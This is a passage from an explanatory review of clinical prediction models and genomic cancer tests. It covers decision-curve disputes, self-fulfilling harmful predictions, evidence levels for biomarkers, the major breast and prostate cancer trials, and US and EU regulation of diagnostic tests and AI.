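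The same review calls for a randomised trial with a comparison arm that does not receive immunotherapy, the marker measured in both arms, and a formal interaction test. Researchers can also use stored samples from a completed randomised trial if they specify the analysis in advance and then replicate it. This is usually more realistic for a new gene score, although the samples have to suit the assay.

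### Disputes about decision curves

Some critics object to combining patients who have different thresholds or benefits. Kerr and colleagues warn against reading a subgroup's net benefit off a curve drawn for all patients. In their example, the combined curve shows a net benefit of 0.196 for a group with a threshold of 40%, but the true value is 0.143. For another group, with a threshold of 60%, it shows 0.134, but the true value is 0.191. They recommend a separate curve for each subgroup.

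In a reply, *Decision curves, calibration, and subgroups*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2017) argued for starting with the whole population. They thought only compelling evidence should justify different conclusions for subgroups, and data within subgroups are often limited. This is a serious constraint in TCGA, where many subgroups have few deaths.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* that net benefit averaged over subgroups can favour the wrong strategy even if all subgroups share a threshold. In their hypothetical example, two groups are the same size, and treatment improves a sick patient's quality of life by 60 points in the first and 45 in the second. Compared with treating everyone, using the model lowers net benefit by 0.0173 in the first group and raises it by 0.0227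 in the second. The average favours the model, but in quality-of-life points the first group loses 60 × 0.0173 = 1.04 and the second gains 45 × 0.0227 = 1.02, so treating everyone is very slightly better.

The real example from Wang and colleagues is less worrying. In men, SCORE2, a model of cardiovascular risk, had a lower net benefit than treating everyone at a threshold of 3%, but in women it had a higher one. The combined result favoured the model. It would be wrong only if the relative effect of cholesterol-lowering drugs were more than 2.16 times as large in men as in women, and a meta-analysis suggests a ratio of about 1.87. Wang and colleagues also suggest that miscalibration may explain the poor result in men, in which case recalibration should remove the conflict. It is worth checking whether the better strategy differs between subgroups, but the problem does not invalidate most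 decision curves.

Researchers also disagree about confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues argue that a rational decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, for example with bootstrap intervals.

In the worked example, suppose the two models disagreed about 18 of the 150 patients who relapsed and 98 of the 850 who did not. The estimate of 40 fewer unnecessary treatments would then have a 95% confidence interval from about 37 more to 117 fewer. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help decide whether more research is needed. A health service that has not yet bought a genomic test faces that decision, so it should ask for the interval.

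Other critics, including Assel and colleagues, argue that the Brier score is a poor guide to clinical value because it covers thresholds that no doctor would use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score is a weighted average, over all thresholds, of a quantity that depends directly on net benefit. It proposes averaging only over clinically relevant thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. This gives a single number for comparing models but can hide a threshold at which one of them does harm.

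### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Using a model changes treatment, which changes the outcomes that the model predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients by changing their treatment and still rank them well by risk afterwards.

In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The following figures illustrate the result for 500 patients with each type of tumour.

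| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Deaths among 1,000 patients | 400 | 500 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Using the model caused 100 extra deaths, and its AUC rose because the patients predicted to do badly did even worse. Doctors already use some scores in a similar way, such as the Manchester score in small cell lung cancer, which is meant to help them avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis.

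A model's AUC can also fall when doctors use its predictions to help patients. Suppose nobody was treated before, and a model identifies 500 patients with a 30% risk of relapse and 500 with a 10% risk. Doctors treat the first group, and its risk falls to 20%. This prevents 50 relapses but lowers the AUC from 0.66 to 0.60, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a useful model.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no variable, doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. The new rule treats only one of the two groups. Under these conditions, a change in the AUC reveals whether the model helped.

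| Who receives treatment under the new rule | Treatment before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

Many genomic scores are meant to spare low-risk patients a chemotherapy that everyone used to receive, as in the third row. If these patients needed the chemotherapy, more of them would relapse and the AUC would fall, so monitoring could reveal the harm. Monitoring would not detect the harm done by withholding an effective treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, as in the first row.

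Using a model can also change its calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived once it was in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a calibrated model stays calibrated after its introduction only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after introduction may therefore reflect harm or benefit. Routine recalibration could hide the harm, because the updated model would correctly predict 30% survival while the same patients still went without radiotherapy.

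The experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* mostly supported the paper. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, described a hospital that reserves intensive rehabilitation after knee surgery for patients with the best predicted recovery, so the others recover slowly, as predicted. Ian Simpson, also at Edinburgh, said the UK's National Health Service does not yet use such models widely. He thought diagnostic tools were less prone to the problem because doctors would probably still make later treatment decisions in the usual way.

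The proofs show that this harm is possible, not how often it occurs. Doctors rarely treat everyone or nobody, and most scores are continuous, so hospitals can't apply the table mechanically. But the simple setting is enough to show that good predictive performance does not guarantee benefit. Simulations with moderate treatment effects also produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

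A poor prediction is most dangerous when it leads doctors to withdraw care. In *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of deaths in neurocritical care, nearly 70% of the patients classified as high risk in the external validation group survived to leave hospital. The decision curve still suggested a net benefit, but it did not account for the particular harm of falsely predicting death. The paper warns against using the model's cut-off to limit treatment.

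van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising doctors or other caregivers to work with or without the model and comparing their patients' outcomes. They also suggest building models that predict each patient's risk under each treatment option. Those models need either large randomised trials or observational data that record everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. TCGA's incomplete treatment records make it a poor source for them.

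## Prospective trials of genomic tests in clinical use

A few gene expression tests have evidence from large randomised trials. Doctors use most of them to decide whether a woman with early breast cancer can skip chemotherapy. None of their formulas was developed from TCGA data, and each breast cancer test took more than a decade to go from a published gene list to a trial result.

### Levels of evidence

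*Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers* (Simon, Paik and Hayes, 2009) ranks studies by how well they can show that a tumour marker should change treatment. The rank depends mainly on where the samples came from and whether the researchers wrote their analysis plan before measuring the marker.

| Category | Source of the samples | Level without confirmation | Level with confirmation |
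|---|---|---|---|
| A | A trial designed to test the marker | I | I |
| B | Stored samples from a trial with another purpose, analysed under a plan written beforehand | II | I, after one or more consistent studies |
| C | A registry that enrolled patients prospectively but did not dictate treatment | III | II, after two or more consistent studies |
| D | Samples that happened to be available | IV–V | IV–V |

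Category B lets researchers reach level I evidence without waiting ten years for a new trial, because they test stored samples from a completed trial in which the patients' treatment and follow-up are already fixed. Simon and colleagues add four conditions. First, the samples should cover at least two thirds of the trial's patients. Second, the assay must already work on stored tissue, and the laboratory staff must not know the outcomes. Third, the plan must specify one complete test, including its weights and cut-offs. Fourth, researchers must get the same result in a second, similar trial. A predictive marker also needs a randomised trial, whereas one uniformly treated group can be enough for a prognostic marker. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) has adopted these conditions in a guideline.

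Results from stored samples need to be confirmed in a second trial. A study of nearly 1,500 stored samples found that women with one type of breast cancer seemed not to benefit from the drug paclitaxel, but a similar trial did not confirm this. In colorectal cancer, stored samples from large randomised trials confirmed that cetuximab and panitumumab work only in tumours without a *KRAS* mutation, and the evidence for this reached level I.

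By these definitions, TCGA belongs in category D because it controlled neither treatment nor follow-up. Most of the public cohorts that researchers use for external validation also belong there. Repeating a result in several of these cohorts makes it more credible that a score tracks survival, but on this scale no number of category D studies amounts to level I evidence.

### From 250 genes to the 21-gene test

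Paik, Shak and colleagues (2004), in *A Multigene Assay to Predict Recurrence of Tamoxifen-Treated, Node-Negative Breast Cancer*, describe the origin of the test now sold as Oncotype DX. The developers chose 250 candidate genes from earlier research and measured them in 447 patients from three studies. They used PCR on formalin-fixed tissue. They retained 16 cancer genes and added five reference genes to normalise each sample on its own. The 16 genes form four groups and three single genes, each measured on a scale where one unit is a doubling:

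unscaled score = 0.47 × HER2 group − 0.34 × oestrogen group + 1.04 × proliferation group + 0.10 × invasion group + 0.05 × CD68 − 0.08 × GSTM1 − 0.07 × BAG1

recurrence score = 20 × (unscaled score − 6.7), limited to between 0 and 100

A tumour with values of 8, 9, 6.5 and 6 for the four groups and 7 for each single gene has an unscaled score of 7.36 and a recurrence score of 13. If the proliferation value were 7.0 instead of 6.5, the recurrence score would be 24. The same increase in the invasion group would add only one point. The test therefore largely measures how fast the tumour is growing, as did the random gene sets of Venet and colleagues.

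The developers then applied the locked formula to 668 stored tumours from B-14, a trial of the oestrogen-blocking drug tamoxifen. Ten-year rates of distant recurrence were 6.8% for scores below 18, 14.3% for scores of 18 to 30, and 30.5% for scores of 31 or more. Paik, Tang and colleagues (2006) tested whether the score also predicted benefit from chemotherapy, using 651 stored tumours from B-20, which had randomised women to tamoxifen with or without chemotherapy. Chemotherapy reduced distant recurrence by about 28 percentage points in women with high scores, but did not reduce it in those with low scores.

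This evidence was much better than that for a typical TCGA score, but it had two flaws. The tumours came from less than a third of each trial's patients, below the two thirds that Simon and colleagues later suggested. The women in B-20 who received only tamoxifen were also among the 447 patients used to build the formula. Any chance association between high scores and recurrence in those women would make high-score patients look worse on tamoxifen alone, and so make chemotherapy look more effective for them. Stored samples from a second randomised trial, in postmenopausal women whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, later supported the finding.

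### The 70-gene test

The 70-gene test, MammaPrint, was developed more like a TCGA signature. Van 't Veer, Dai and colleagues (2002) started from about 25,000 genes in frozen tumours from 78 young Dutch women, 34 of whom had developed metastases within five years. The first large test, in 295 women, gave a hazard ratio for distant metastasis of 5.1 between the poor and good groups, but it included many of the original 78. A later test in about 300 women from five European centres, none of whom had been used in development, gave a hazard ratio of 2.3. A drop of this size is consistent with optimism in the first estimate, though the patients also differed. Venet and colleagues tested their random gene sets on the same 295 women.

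During MINDACT, the trial of the 70-gene test, a change in the solution used to extract RNA temporarily shifted the results, and the laboratory classified some low-risk tumours as high-risk. Running a score built on TCGA on stored data would not reveal this problem before the score reached a clinic.

### Four randomised trials

All four trials tested whether women with a favourable score need chemotherapy as well as endocrine therapy, which blocks or lowers oestrogen. Nearly all the patients had tumours with hormone receptors and without high levels of the protein HER2.

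*Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer* (Sparano, Gray et al., 2018) reports on TAILORx, which enrolled 10,273 women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Women with a recurrence score of 10 or lower received endocrine therapy alone, and those with 26 or higher also received chemotherapy. The trial randomised only women with scores from 11 to 25. According to *The clinician's perspective on the 21-gene assay in early breast cancer*, the trial lowered the developers' original cut-offs of 18 and 31 to reduce the risk of undertreating patients.

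*21-Gene Assay to Inform Chemotherapy Benefit in Node-Positive Breast Cancer* (Kalinsky, Barlow and colleagues, 2021) describes RxPONDER, which randomised women with one to three affected lymph nodes and a score of 25 or lower on the 21-gene assay. MINDACT assessed each woman's risk twice, once from clinical variables and once with the 70-gene test, and randomised treatment only if the two disagreed. OPTIMA, which reported in May 2026, compared giving chemotherapy to everyone with giving it only to patients who scored above 60 on the 50-gene Prosigna test. Its patients were 40 or older, and some had as many as nine affected nodes.

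In the table, a hazard ratio above 1 means that patients did worse without chemotherapy. The ratios for RxPONDER and MINDACT are the reciprocals of the published figures.

| Trial | Patients randomised | Endpoint in the table | Without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Latest median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILORx, scores 11 to 25 | 6,711 | Invasive disease-free survival, 9 years | 83.3% | 84.3% | 1.08 (0.94 to 1.24) | 11.0 years |
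| RxPONDER, postmenopausal | 5,083 in all | Invasive disease-free survival, 5 years | 91.9% | 91.3% | 0.98 (0.79 to 1.22) | 8.0 years |
| RxPONDER, premenopausal | | Invasive disease-free survival, 5 years | 89.0% | 93.9% | 1.67 (1.20 to 2.33) | 8.0 years |
| MINDACT, high clinical and low genomic risk | 1,497 | Distant metastasis-free survival, 8 years | 89.4% | 92.0% | 1.52 (1.09 to 2.08) | 8.7 years |
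| OPTIMA, test-directed against standard care | 4,429 | Invasive breast cancer-free survival, 5 years | 90.3% (test-directed) | 91.8% | 1.03 | 4.0 years |

Invasive disease-free survival is the time until an invasive recurrence, a second primary cancer or death. The TAILORx figures come from the trial's main analysis. *Trial Assigning Individualized Options for Treatment (TAILORx)*, by Sparano and colleagues, updates that analysis to a median follow-up of 11 years and reaches the same conclusion. The OPTIMA figures come from The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial*. HMP Global Learning Network reports 90.4% and 91.5% for OPTIMA, a slightly smaller gap.

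The trials provide less evidence on whether a gene test beats clinical variables. *Using Breast Cancer Gene Expression Signatures in Clinical Practice* notes that only MINDACT compared its test with an established clinical model. Sparano and colleagues applied MINDACT's clinical criteria to TAILORx and classified 74% of the randomised women as being at low clinical risk. They saw no sign of benefit from chemotherapy in either clinical risk group. Many of the low-risk women might have avoided chemotherapy on clinical grounds alone. In MINDACT, the 70-gene test could spare about 46% of the women at high clinical risk from chemotherapy.

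### What "non-inferior" leaves unsettled

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a treatment is worse than the standard by more than a chosen margin. TAILORx defined an unacceptable loss as a fall in five-year invasive disease-free survival from 90% to 87%, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of ln(0.87)/ln(0.90) = 1.32. The trial was large enough to have only a 5% chance of missing a loss of that size.

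The upper limit of the confidence interval was 1.24, inside the margin, but this doesn't show that the treatments are equal. With a hazard ratio of 1.24, nine-year survival without chemotherapy would be 0.843^1.24, or 80.9%, compared with 84.3% with chemotherapy. Chemotherapy could therefore still prevent up to 3.4 events per 100 women. At the lower limit of the interval, it would cause about one extra event per 100.

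Combining different kinds of events in one endpoint can also obscure an effect. Of the 836 first events in TAILORx, 199 were distant recurrences, the kind of event that chemotherapy mainly prevents. If omitting chemotherapy raised distant recurrences by 30% and changed nothing else, the overall hazard ratio would be only about 1.07. The hazard ratio for distant recurrence was 1.10, and its p-value of 0.48 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.84 to 1.43.

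Women who don't follow their assigned treatment make the groups more alike, which favours a finding of non-inferiority. In TAILORx, 18.4% of the women assigned to chemotherapy did not receive it, and 5.4% of those assigned to endocrine therapy alone also had chemotherapy. This shrinks a true difference to about 76% of its size, so the trial needed 1.73 times as many patients (1/0.76²), and the investigators raised their target by that amount. Comparing women by the treatment they received gave a hazard ratio of 1.14 (0.99 to 1.31), although that comparison is no longer randomised.

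The conclusion drawn from MINDACT depends heavily on which statistical criterion is used. The trial mainly asked whether women at high clinical but low genomic risk would do well without chemotherapy, defined as a five-year distant metastasis-free survival with a confidence interval entirely above 92%. *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.1% (93.1 to 96.6) in 644 women, which met that criterion. But the randomised comparison favoured chemotherapy by 1.5 percentage points at five years and 2.6 at eight, so treating about 38 such women would prevent one metastasis or death by eight years. Whether that benefit justifies the side effects is a judgement about the treatment threshold, which the 92% boundary cannot settle.

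OPTIMA's investigators consulted patients and doctors before setting their limit at three percentage points at five years, according to the University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* (2026). Among the 68% of patients with low scores, 93.6% were free of recurrence at five years without chemotherapy and 94.8% with it. Robert Stein, who led the trial, says chemotherapy would prevent at most two recurrences per 100 of these patients.

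That limit applies to the low-score group as a whole. In patients with four to nine affected nodes, the hazard ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.62 to 2.29. The upper end would mean a loss of about eight percentage points, so the trial has not shown that these patients can safely skip chemotherapy, although their result is consistent with the rest. Median follow-up is also only four years. Stein argues that most of chemotherapy's effect on recurrence appears within five years, but the gap between the arms in MINDACT kept widening after that, and more than half of the recurrences in TAILORx came later.

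### Younger women

The trials' results conflict most for premenopausal women. A planned interim analysis of RxPONDER showed that the benefit of chemotherapy differed by menopausal status (P = 0.008). The evidence from the other trials comes from smaller subgroups.

| Group | Endpoint | With chemotherapy | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILORx, 50 or younger, score 11 to 15 | Free of distant recurrence, 9 years | 98.0% | 97.2% | 0.8 |
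| TAILORx, 50 or younger, score 16 to 20 | Free of distant recurrence, 9 years | 95.2% | 93.6% | 1.6 |
| TAILORx, 50 or younger, score 21 to 25 | Free of distant recurrence, 9 years | 93.4% | 86.9% | 6.5 |
| MINDACT, 50 or younger | Distant metastasis-free survival, 8 years | 93.6% | 88.6% | 5.0 |
| MINDACT, over 50 | Distant metastasis-free survival, 8 years | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.2 |
| OPTIMA, premenopausal, low score | Invasive breast cancer-free survival, 5 years | 95.5% | 94.2% | 1.3 |

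MINDACT alone would not establish that age affects the benefit of chemotherapy. That benefit differs by 4.8 points between the two age groups, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 12. The case is stronger because the same pattern appears in TAILORx and RxPONDER, with different tests and patients. In TAILORx the difference persisted at 12 years. Among younger women with scores of 21 to 25, 82.4% of those who had chemotherapy were alive without invasive disease, compared with 75.0% of those who did not, according to PracticeUpdate's *Longer-Term Follow-Up Confirms Many With Early-Stage Breast Cancer Can Skip Chemotherapy*.

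Chemotherapy may help these premenopausal women by damaging their ovaries, which brings on early menopause and lowers oestrogen. Drugs that suppress the ovaries could lower oestrogen with fewer side effects, but only 13% of the premenopausal women randomised in TAILORx received ovarian suppression. Sparano has noted that the benefit of chemotherapy was largely in women aged 46 to 50, who are much more likely than younger women to enter menopause after chemotherapy.

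*AMH Testing Predicts Chemotherapy Benefit in RxPONDER Breast Cancer* (Targeted Oncology, 2026) describes an analysis of RxPONDER that tested this idea with blood samples. Researchers measured anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH), which indicates how many eggs the ovaries still hold, in 1,556 women under 55. Chemotherapy cut the event rate by more than half among the 998 women with at least 10 picograms per millilitre (hazard ratio 0.46, 0.33 to 0.65). It did not help the other 558 (1.27, 0.81 to 1.99).

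By the criteria of Simon and colleagues, this is a good category B study. The cut-off was set in advance, the laboratory staff did not know the outcomes, and the samples covered 73% of eligible patients. As a category B study, it provides level II evidence until a second trial confirms the result. It also shows that the best predictor of chemotherapy benefit in these women may lie outside the tumour, where a model trained on tumour RNA cannot detect it.

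OPTIMA required ovarian suppression for premenopausal patients unless chemotherapy had already stopped their ovaries from working, and chemotherapy added little benefit for them. This supports the explanation that chemotherapy helps premenopausal women at least partly by suppressing their ovaries, but the hazard ratio of 1.04 has an interval from 0.60 to 1.80, and the trial excluded women under 40. OFSET, a randomised trial listed by NRG Oncology (2025), tests this directly by adding chemotherapy to ovarian suppression in premenopausal women with recurrence scores of 25 or lower.

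### What each trial design costs

A marker-strategy trial randomises patients to test-guided treatment or usual care. Simon and colleagues consider this a very inefficient way to measure clinical utility, because many patients receive the same treatment whichever group they are in.

Suppose a test would change treatment for 30% of patients, and chemotherapy raises five-year event-free survival in those patients from 85% to 90%. The other 70% receive the same treatment either way, so the difference between the two groups shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1.5. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the trial must be about 11 times as large. The table compares this with other designs, assuming 80% power and no loss to follow-up.

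| Design | Patients tested | Patients randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Marker strategy: randomise everyone to use the test or not | 7,600 | 15,200 |
| Marker-stratified: test everyone, randomise everyone to treatment, and check whether the effect differs by result | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Test everyone and randomise only those whose treatment the test would change | 4,600 | 1,400 |
| Single-arm low-risk: follow low-risk patients without chemotherapy | 1,900 | None; 570 followed |

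The marker-stratified row assumes that chemotherapy has no effect in the other 70% of patients. The marker-stratified design is the only one of the four that directly tests whether a marker is predictive. The third design resembles MINDACT's and needs far fewer randomised patients, but it assumes that doctors agree on what usual care is. OPTIMA used a marker strategy, which was feasible because the test changed treatment for 68% of patients instead of 30%. The investigators also had scores for the control group, so they could restrict the comparison to low-score patients.

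The single-arm design is the cheapest and can be convincing when the risk is very low. In TAILORx, 1,619 women with scores of 10 or lower received endocrine therapy, almost all without chemotherapy, and 96.8% were free of distant recurrence after nine years. Even a perfect drug could have prevented distant recurrence in only about three more women per 100. If the risk had been 15%, the same design would have provided little evidence about whether to withhold chemotherapy. Researchers must also choose the threshold for "low" before they see the results.

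Even the cheaper designs take years. TAILORx began enrolling in 2006 and reported its main result in 2018. Simon and colleagues warned in 2009 that a test could become obsolete before such a trial finished.

### Two prostate cancer tests

Decipher is a 22-gene test for men with prostate cancer. Erho, Crisan and colleagues (2013) built it from formalin-fixed tumours of 545 men who had surgery at the Mayo Clinic, using 359 for training and 186 for testing. It differs from a TCGA prostate model mainly in its outcome, metastasis, which the Mayo records had enough follow-up to study.

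Feng, Huang and colleagues (2021) then tested the locked score in a completed trial, RTOG 9601, which had randomised 760 men with recurrent cancer to radiotherapy with or without two years of the hormone drug bicalutamide. Each increase of 0.1 in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a 17% higher rate of metastasis (95% confidence interval 5% to 32%). Only 352 of the 760 men had usable samples, so selection could have affected the result. The absolute survival gain from bicalutamide was larger at higher scores, but a constant relative effect would produce the same pattern. Two phase 3 trials, NRG-GU009 and NRG-GU010, use the score to decide which men enter a randomised comparison of standard treatment with less hormone treatment and which enter a comparison with more.

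ArteraAI's prostate test uses a neural network to analyse images of the biopsy slides together with a few clinical variables, and uses no gene expression. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) used data on 5,727 men from five randomised trials of radiotherapy to develop and test a version to predict who benefits from hormone therapy. They locked the model before testing it on one of these trials, RTOG 9408, whose 1,594 men had received radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy.

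| Model's result | Men | Hazard ratio for metastasis with hormone therapy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) |
| Negative | 1,051 | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |

The interaction test gave a p-value of 0.01. Because the training trials had assigned hormone therapy at random, the developers could estimate its effect without the confounding that makes TCGA's treatment records hard to use. The result still comes from one category B study, so it is level II on the scale above.

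In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised ArteraAI Prostate to estimate a man's long-term risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The authorisation covers this prognostic use but not the prediction of benefit from hormone therapy.

### Has a TCGA-trained model reached a trial?

The 21-gene and 70-gene formulas are older than TCGA, and Prosigna, Decipher and ArteraAI were trained on other patients. No well-known trial up to late 2026 has based treatment on a risk score trained on TCGA. A small trial may have done so, since trial registrations don't have to name the data used to train a score.

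In 2013, TCGA researchers divided endometrial cancers into four molecular groups with very different outcomes. Pathologists can now approximate these groups by sequencing one gene, *POLE*, and staining tumour tissue for a few proteins. PORTEC-4a, a European trial, randomised women with endometrial cancer to standard radiotherapy or to treatment guided by a molecular profile that includes these markers. The profile does not require laboratories to reproduce a weighted sum of expression values, and most of its measurements use methods that hospitals already had.

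## Regulation, reporting and monitoring after deployment

A laboratory in the United States can legally sell a prognostic score without a trial, and in most states nobody outside the laboratory has to check first that the score predicts outcomes. In the European Union, an independent body usually reviews the evidence before a company can sell a test. Neither system generally requires proof that patients do better with the test, so the demand for that proof usually comes from whoever pays for the test.

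### Laboratory tests in the United States

The quickest US route to patients is the laboratory-developed test, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Oncotype DX is one such test. That laboratory needs a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administer. The laboratory applies through its state's survey agency and undergoes regular inspections.

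According to AACC, an association of laboratory scientists, laboratory-developed tests belong to CLIA's strictest category. Laboratories must follow rules on staff, quality control and proficiency testing. They must demonstrate a test's analytical validity but do not have to demonstrate its clinical validity. Changing a test that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared creates a new laboratory-developed test, so a laboratory that applied its own TCGA formula to readings from a cleared kit would fall under the same rules.

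A laboratory could therefore meet CLIA's requirements with a score that is perfectly reproducible but unrelated to survival. Inspectors would also be unlikely to catch errors in gene lists and sample labels like those in the Duke tests. In a statement with FDA, CMS (2024) rejected expanding CLIA to fill this gap because CMS "does not have the expertise to assure that tests work". New York is an exception among the states because its health department reviews evidence of clinical validity before a laboratory may offer such a test to patients there.

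For decades FDA maintained that it had authority over laboratory-developed tests but mostly chose not to use it. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*, a rule issued in May 2024, would have ended that policy in stages. It added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the definition of diagnostic products. On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas annulled the rule, finding that it exceeded the agency's authority. FDA did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025).

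The agency deleted the ten words that September. In the accompanying notice, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), FDA estimated that losing the rule saves about $1.4 billion a year in costs and forgoes about $3.7 billion a year in benefits. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the rule's costs could have exceeded its benefits. The American Hospital Association calls the result a "return to enforcement discretion". That understates the change, since the court rejected FDA's claim to authority, and the agency would probably need a new law to regulate these tests.

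### Device routes and planned changes

A developer who sells a kit or software to other laboratories still needs FDA authorisation. US law exempts some decision-support software, but not software that analyses signals from a diagnostic device.

| Route | When it applies | What the developer must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent | Prosigna, compared with MammaPrint |
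| De Novo | The device is a new type with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | MammaPrint, ArteraAI Prostate |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is high-risk | The same assurance, usually with more clinical data | FoundationOne CDx, which matches patients to drugs |

The evidence for a prognostic score consists mainly of its analytical performance and a test of the locked model in independent patients, for which stored samples can be enough. FDA authorised MammaPrint in 2007, nine years before the first results of the MINDACT trial, so the authorisation could not have rested on evidence that patients could safely skip chemotherapy based on the test.

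A device normally has to stay as FDA reviewed it, which is a problem for a model that needs recalibration. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), developers may include in any of the three kinds of application a plan that describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and validate them, and what effect the changes could have. Once FDA has accepted the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time.

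For a TCGA score, the plan might allow a yearly update of the baseline survival if at least 200 new events are available. The developer would have to test the update on patients who had not contributed to it, and keep the old version if calibration did not improve. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some changes still require a new submission. Turning a prognostic score into a test of who benefits from a drug would almost certainly require one.

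### The EU diagnostics regulation

The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) sorts tests into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D. A prognostic score for cancer would normally be in class C. The developer needs a quality management system and a technical file, and must provide evidence that the genes are associated with the disease or outcome (scientific validity), that the assay measures them accurately (analytical performance), and that the score tracks outcomes in the intended patients (clinical performance).

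The developer sends the file to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify products. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the developer can put the CE mark on the test and register it in the EU's device database. A study whose results guide patients' treatment needs a separate application to the member state where it takes place.

The regulation does not require a trial showing that patients live longer. According to its preamble, the benefit of a diagnostic test is the accurate medical information it provides, because the final outcome depends on the treatment that follows.

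Article 5(5) of the regulation lets hospitals make a test for their own patients without going through a notified body. They must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, publish a declaration about the test, and keep the test within their own institution. A company cannot use this exemption to sell a score.

These rules may soon change. The European Commission proposed simplifying them in December 2025, and the European Parliament was due to vote on simplification in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

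### Which AI Act date applies to diagnostic software

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. A joint document from the EU's AI Board and the MDCG (2025), a group of member-state representatives who advise on the device rules, explains when medical AI counts as high-risk. The AI must be a medical product or a safety component of one, and the product must need assessment by a notified body. Diagnostic software in classes B, C and D meets both conditions, but in-house hospital tests under Article 5(5) of the device rules do not.

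The high-risk duties for such software start on 2 August 2028. The July 2026 amendment, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), set this date for products under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which include the IVDR. For the uses listed in Annex III, the date is 2 December 2027. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* likewise describes the political agreement behind the amendment as a one-year delay from August 2027.

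A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If a developer certified a score in 2027 and refitted its coefficients in 2029, the refitting could bring the score under the Act. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* that the MDCG document also covers changes a manufacturer plans in advance.

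The data requirements will be the hardest for a TCGA model to meet. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and MDCG lists age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition among the characteristics to cover. TCGA's patients mostly had surgery, and none was diagnosed after 2013. A developer could hardly justify using these data for patients treated in 2028 without adding more recent cohorts.

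A neural network clearly counts as AI under the AI Act, but a simple weighted sum of genes may not, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression. The IVDR applies in both cases, so the question affects only the AI Act's additional duties.

### What payers add

| Regime | Analytical validity | Clinical validity | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
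| CLIA | Required | Not required | Not required |
| New York State review | Required | Required | Not required |
| FDA device routes | Required | Required | Not normally required as trial evidence |
| EU diagnostics regulation | Required | Required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Adds duties on accuracy, data and oversight | No separate requirement | Not required |
| Medicare's MolDX programme | Required | Required | Required |

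Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays only for services that are reasonable and necessary for a patient's care. MolDX, which assesses molecular tests for Medicare in more than half of the states, asks laboratories for a dossier that includes evidence of clinical utility. Private insurers often rely on treatment guidelines. Some states require insurers to cover a biomarker test if it has FDA clearance, Medicare coverage or support in guidelines. A test that qualifies through clearance alone may lack evidence of clinical utility.

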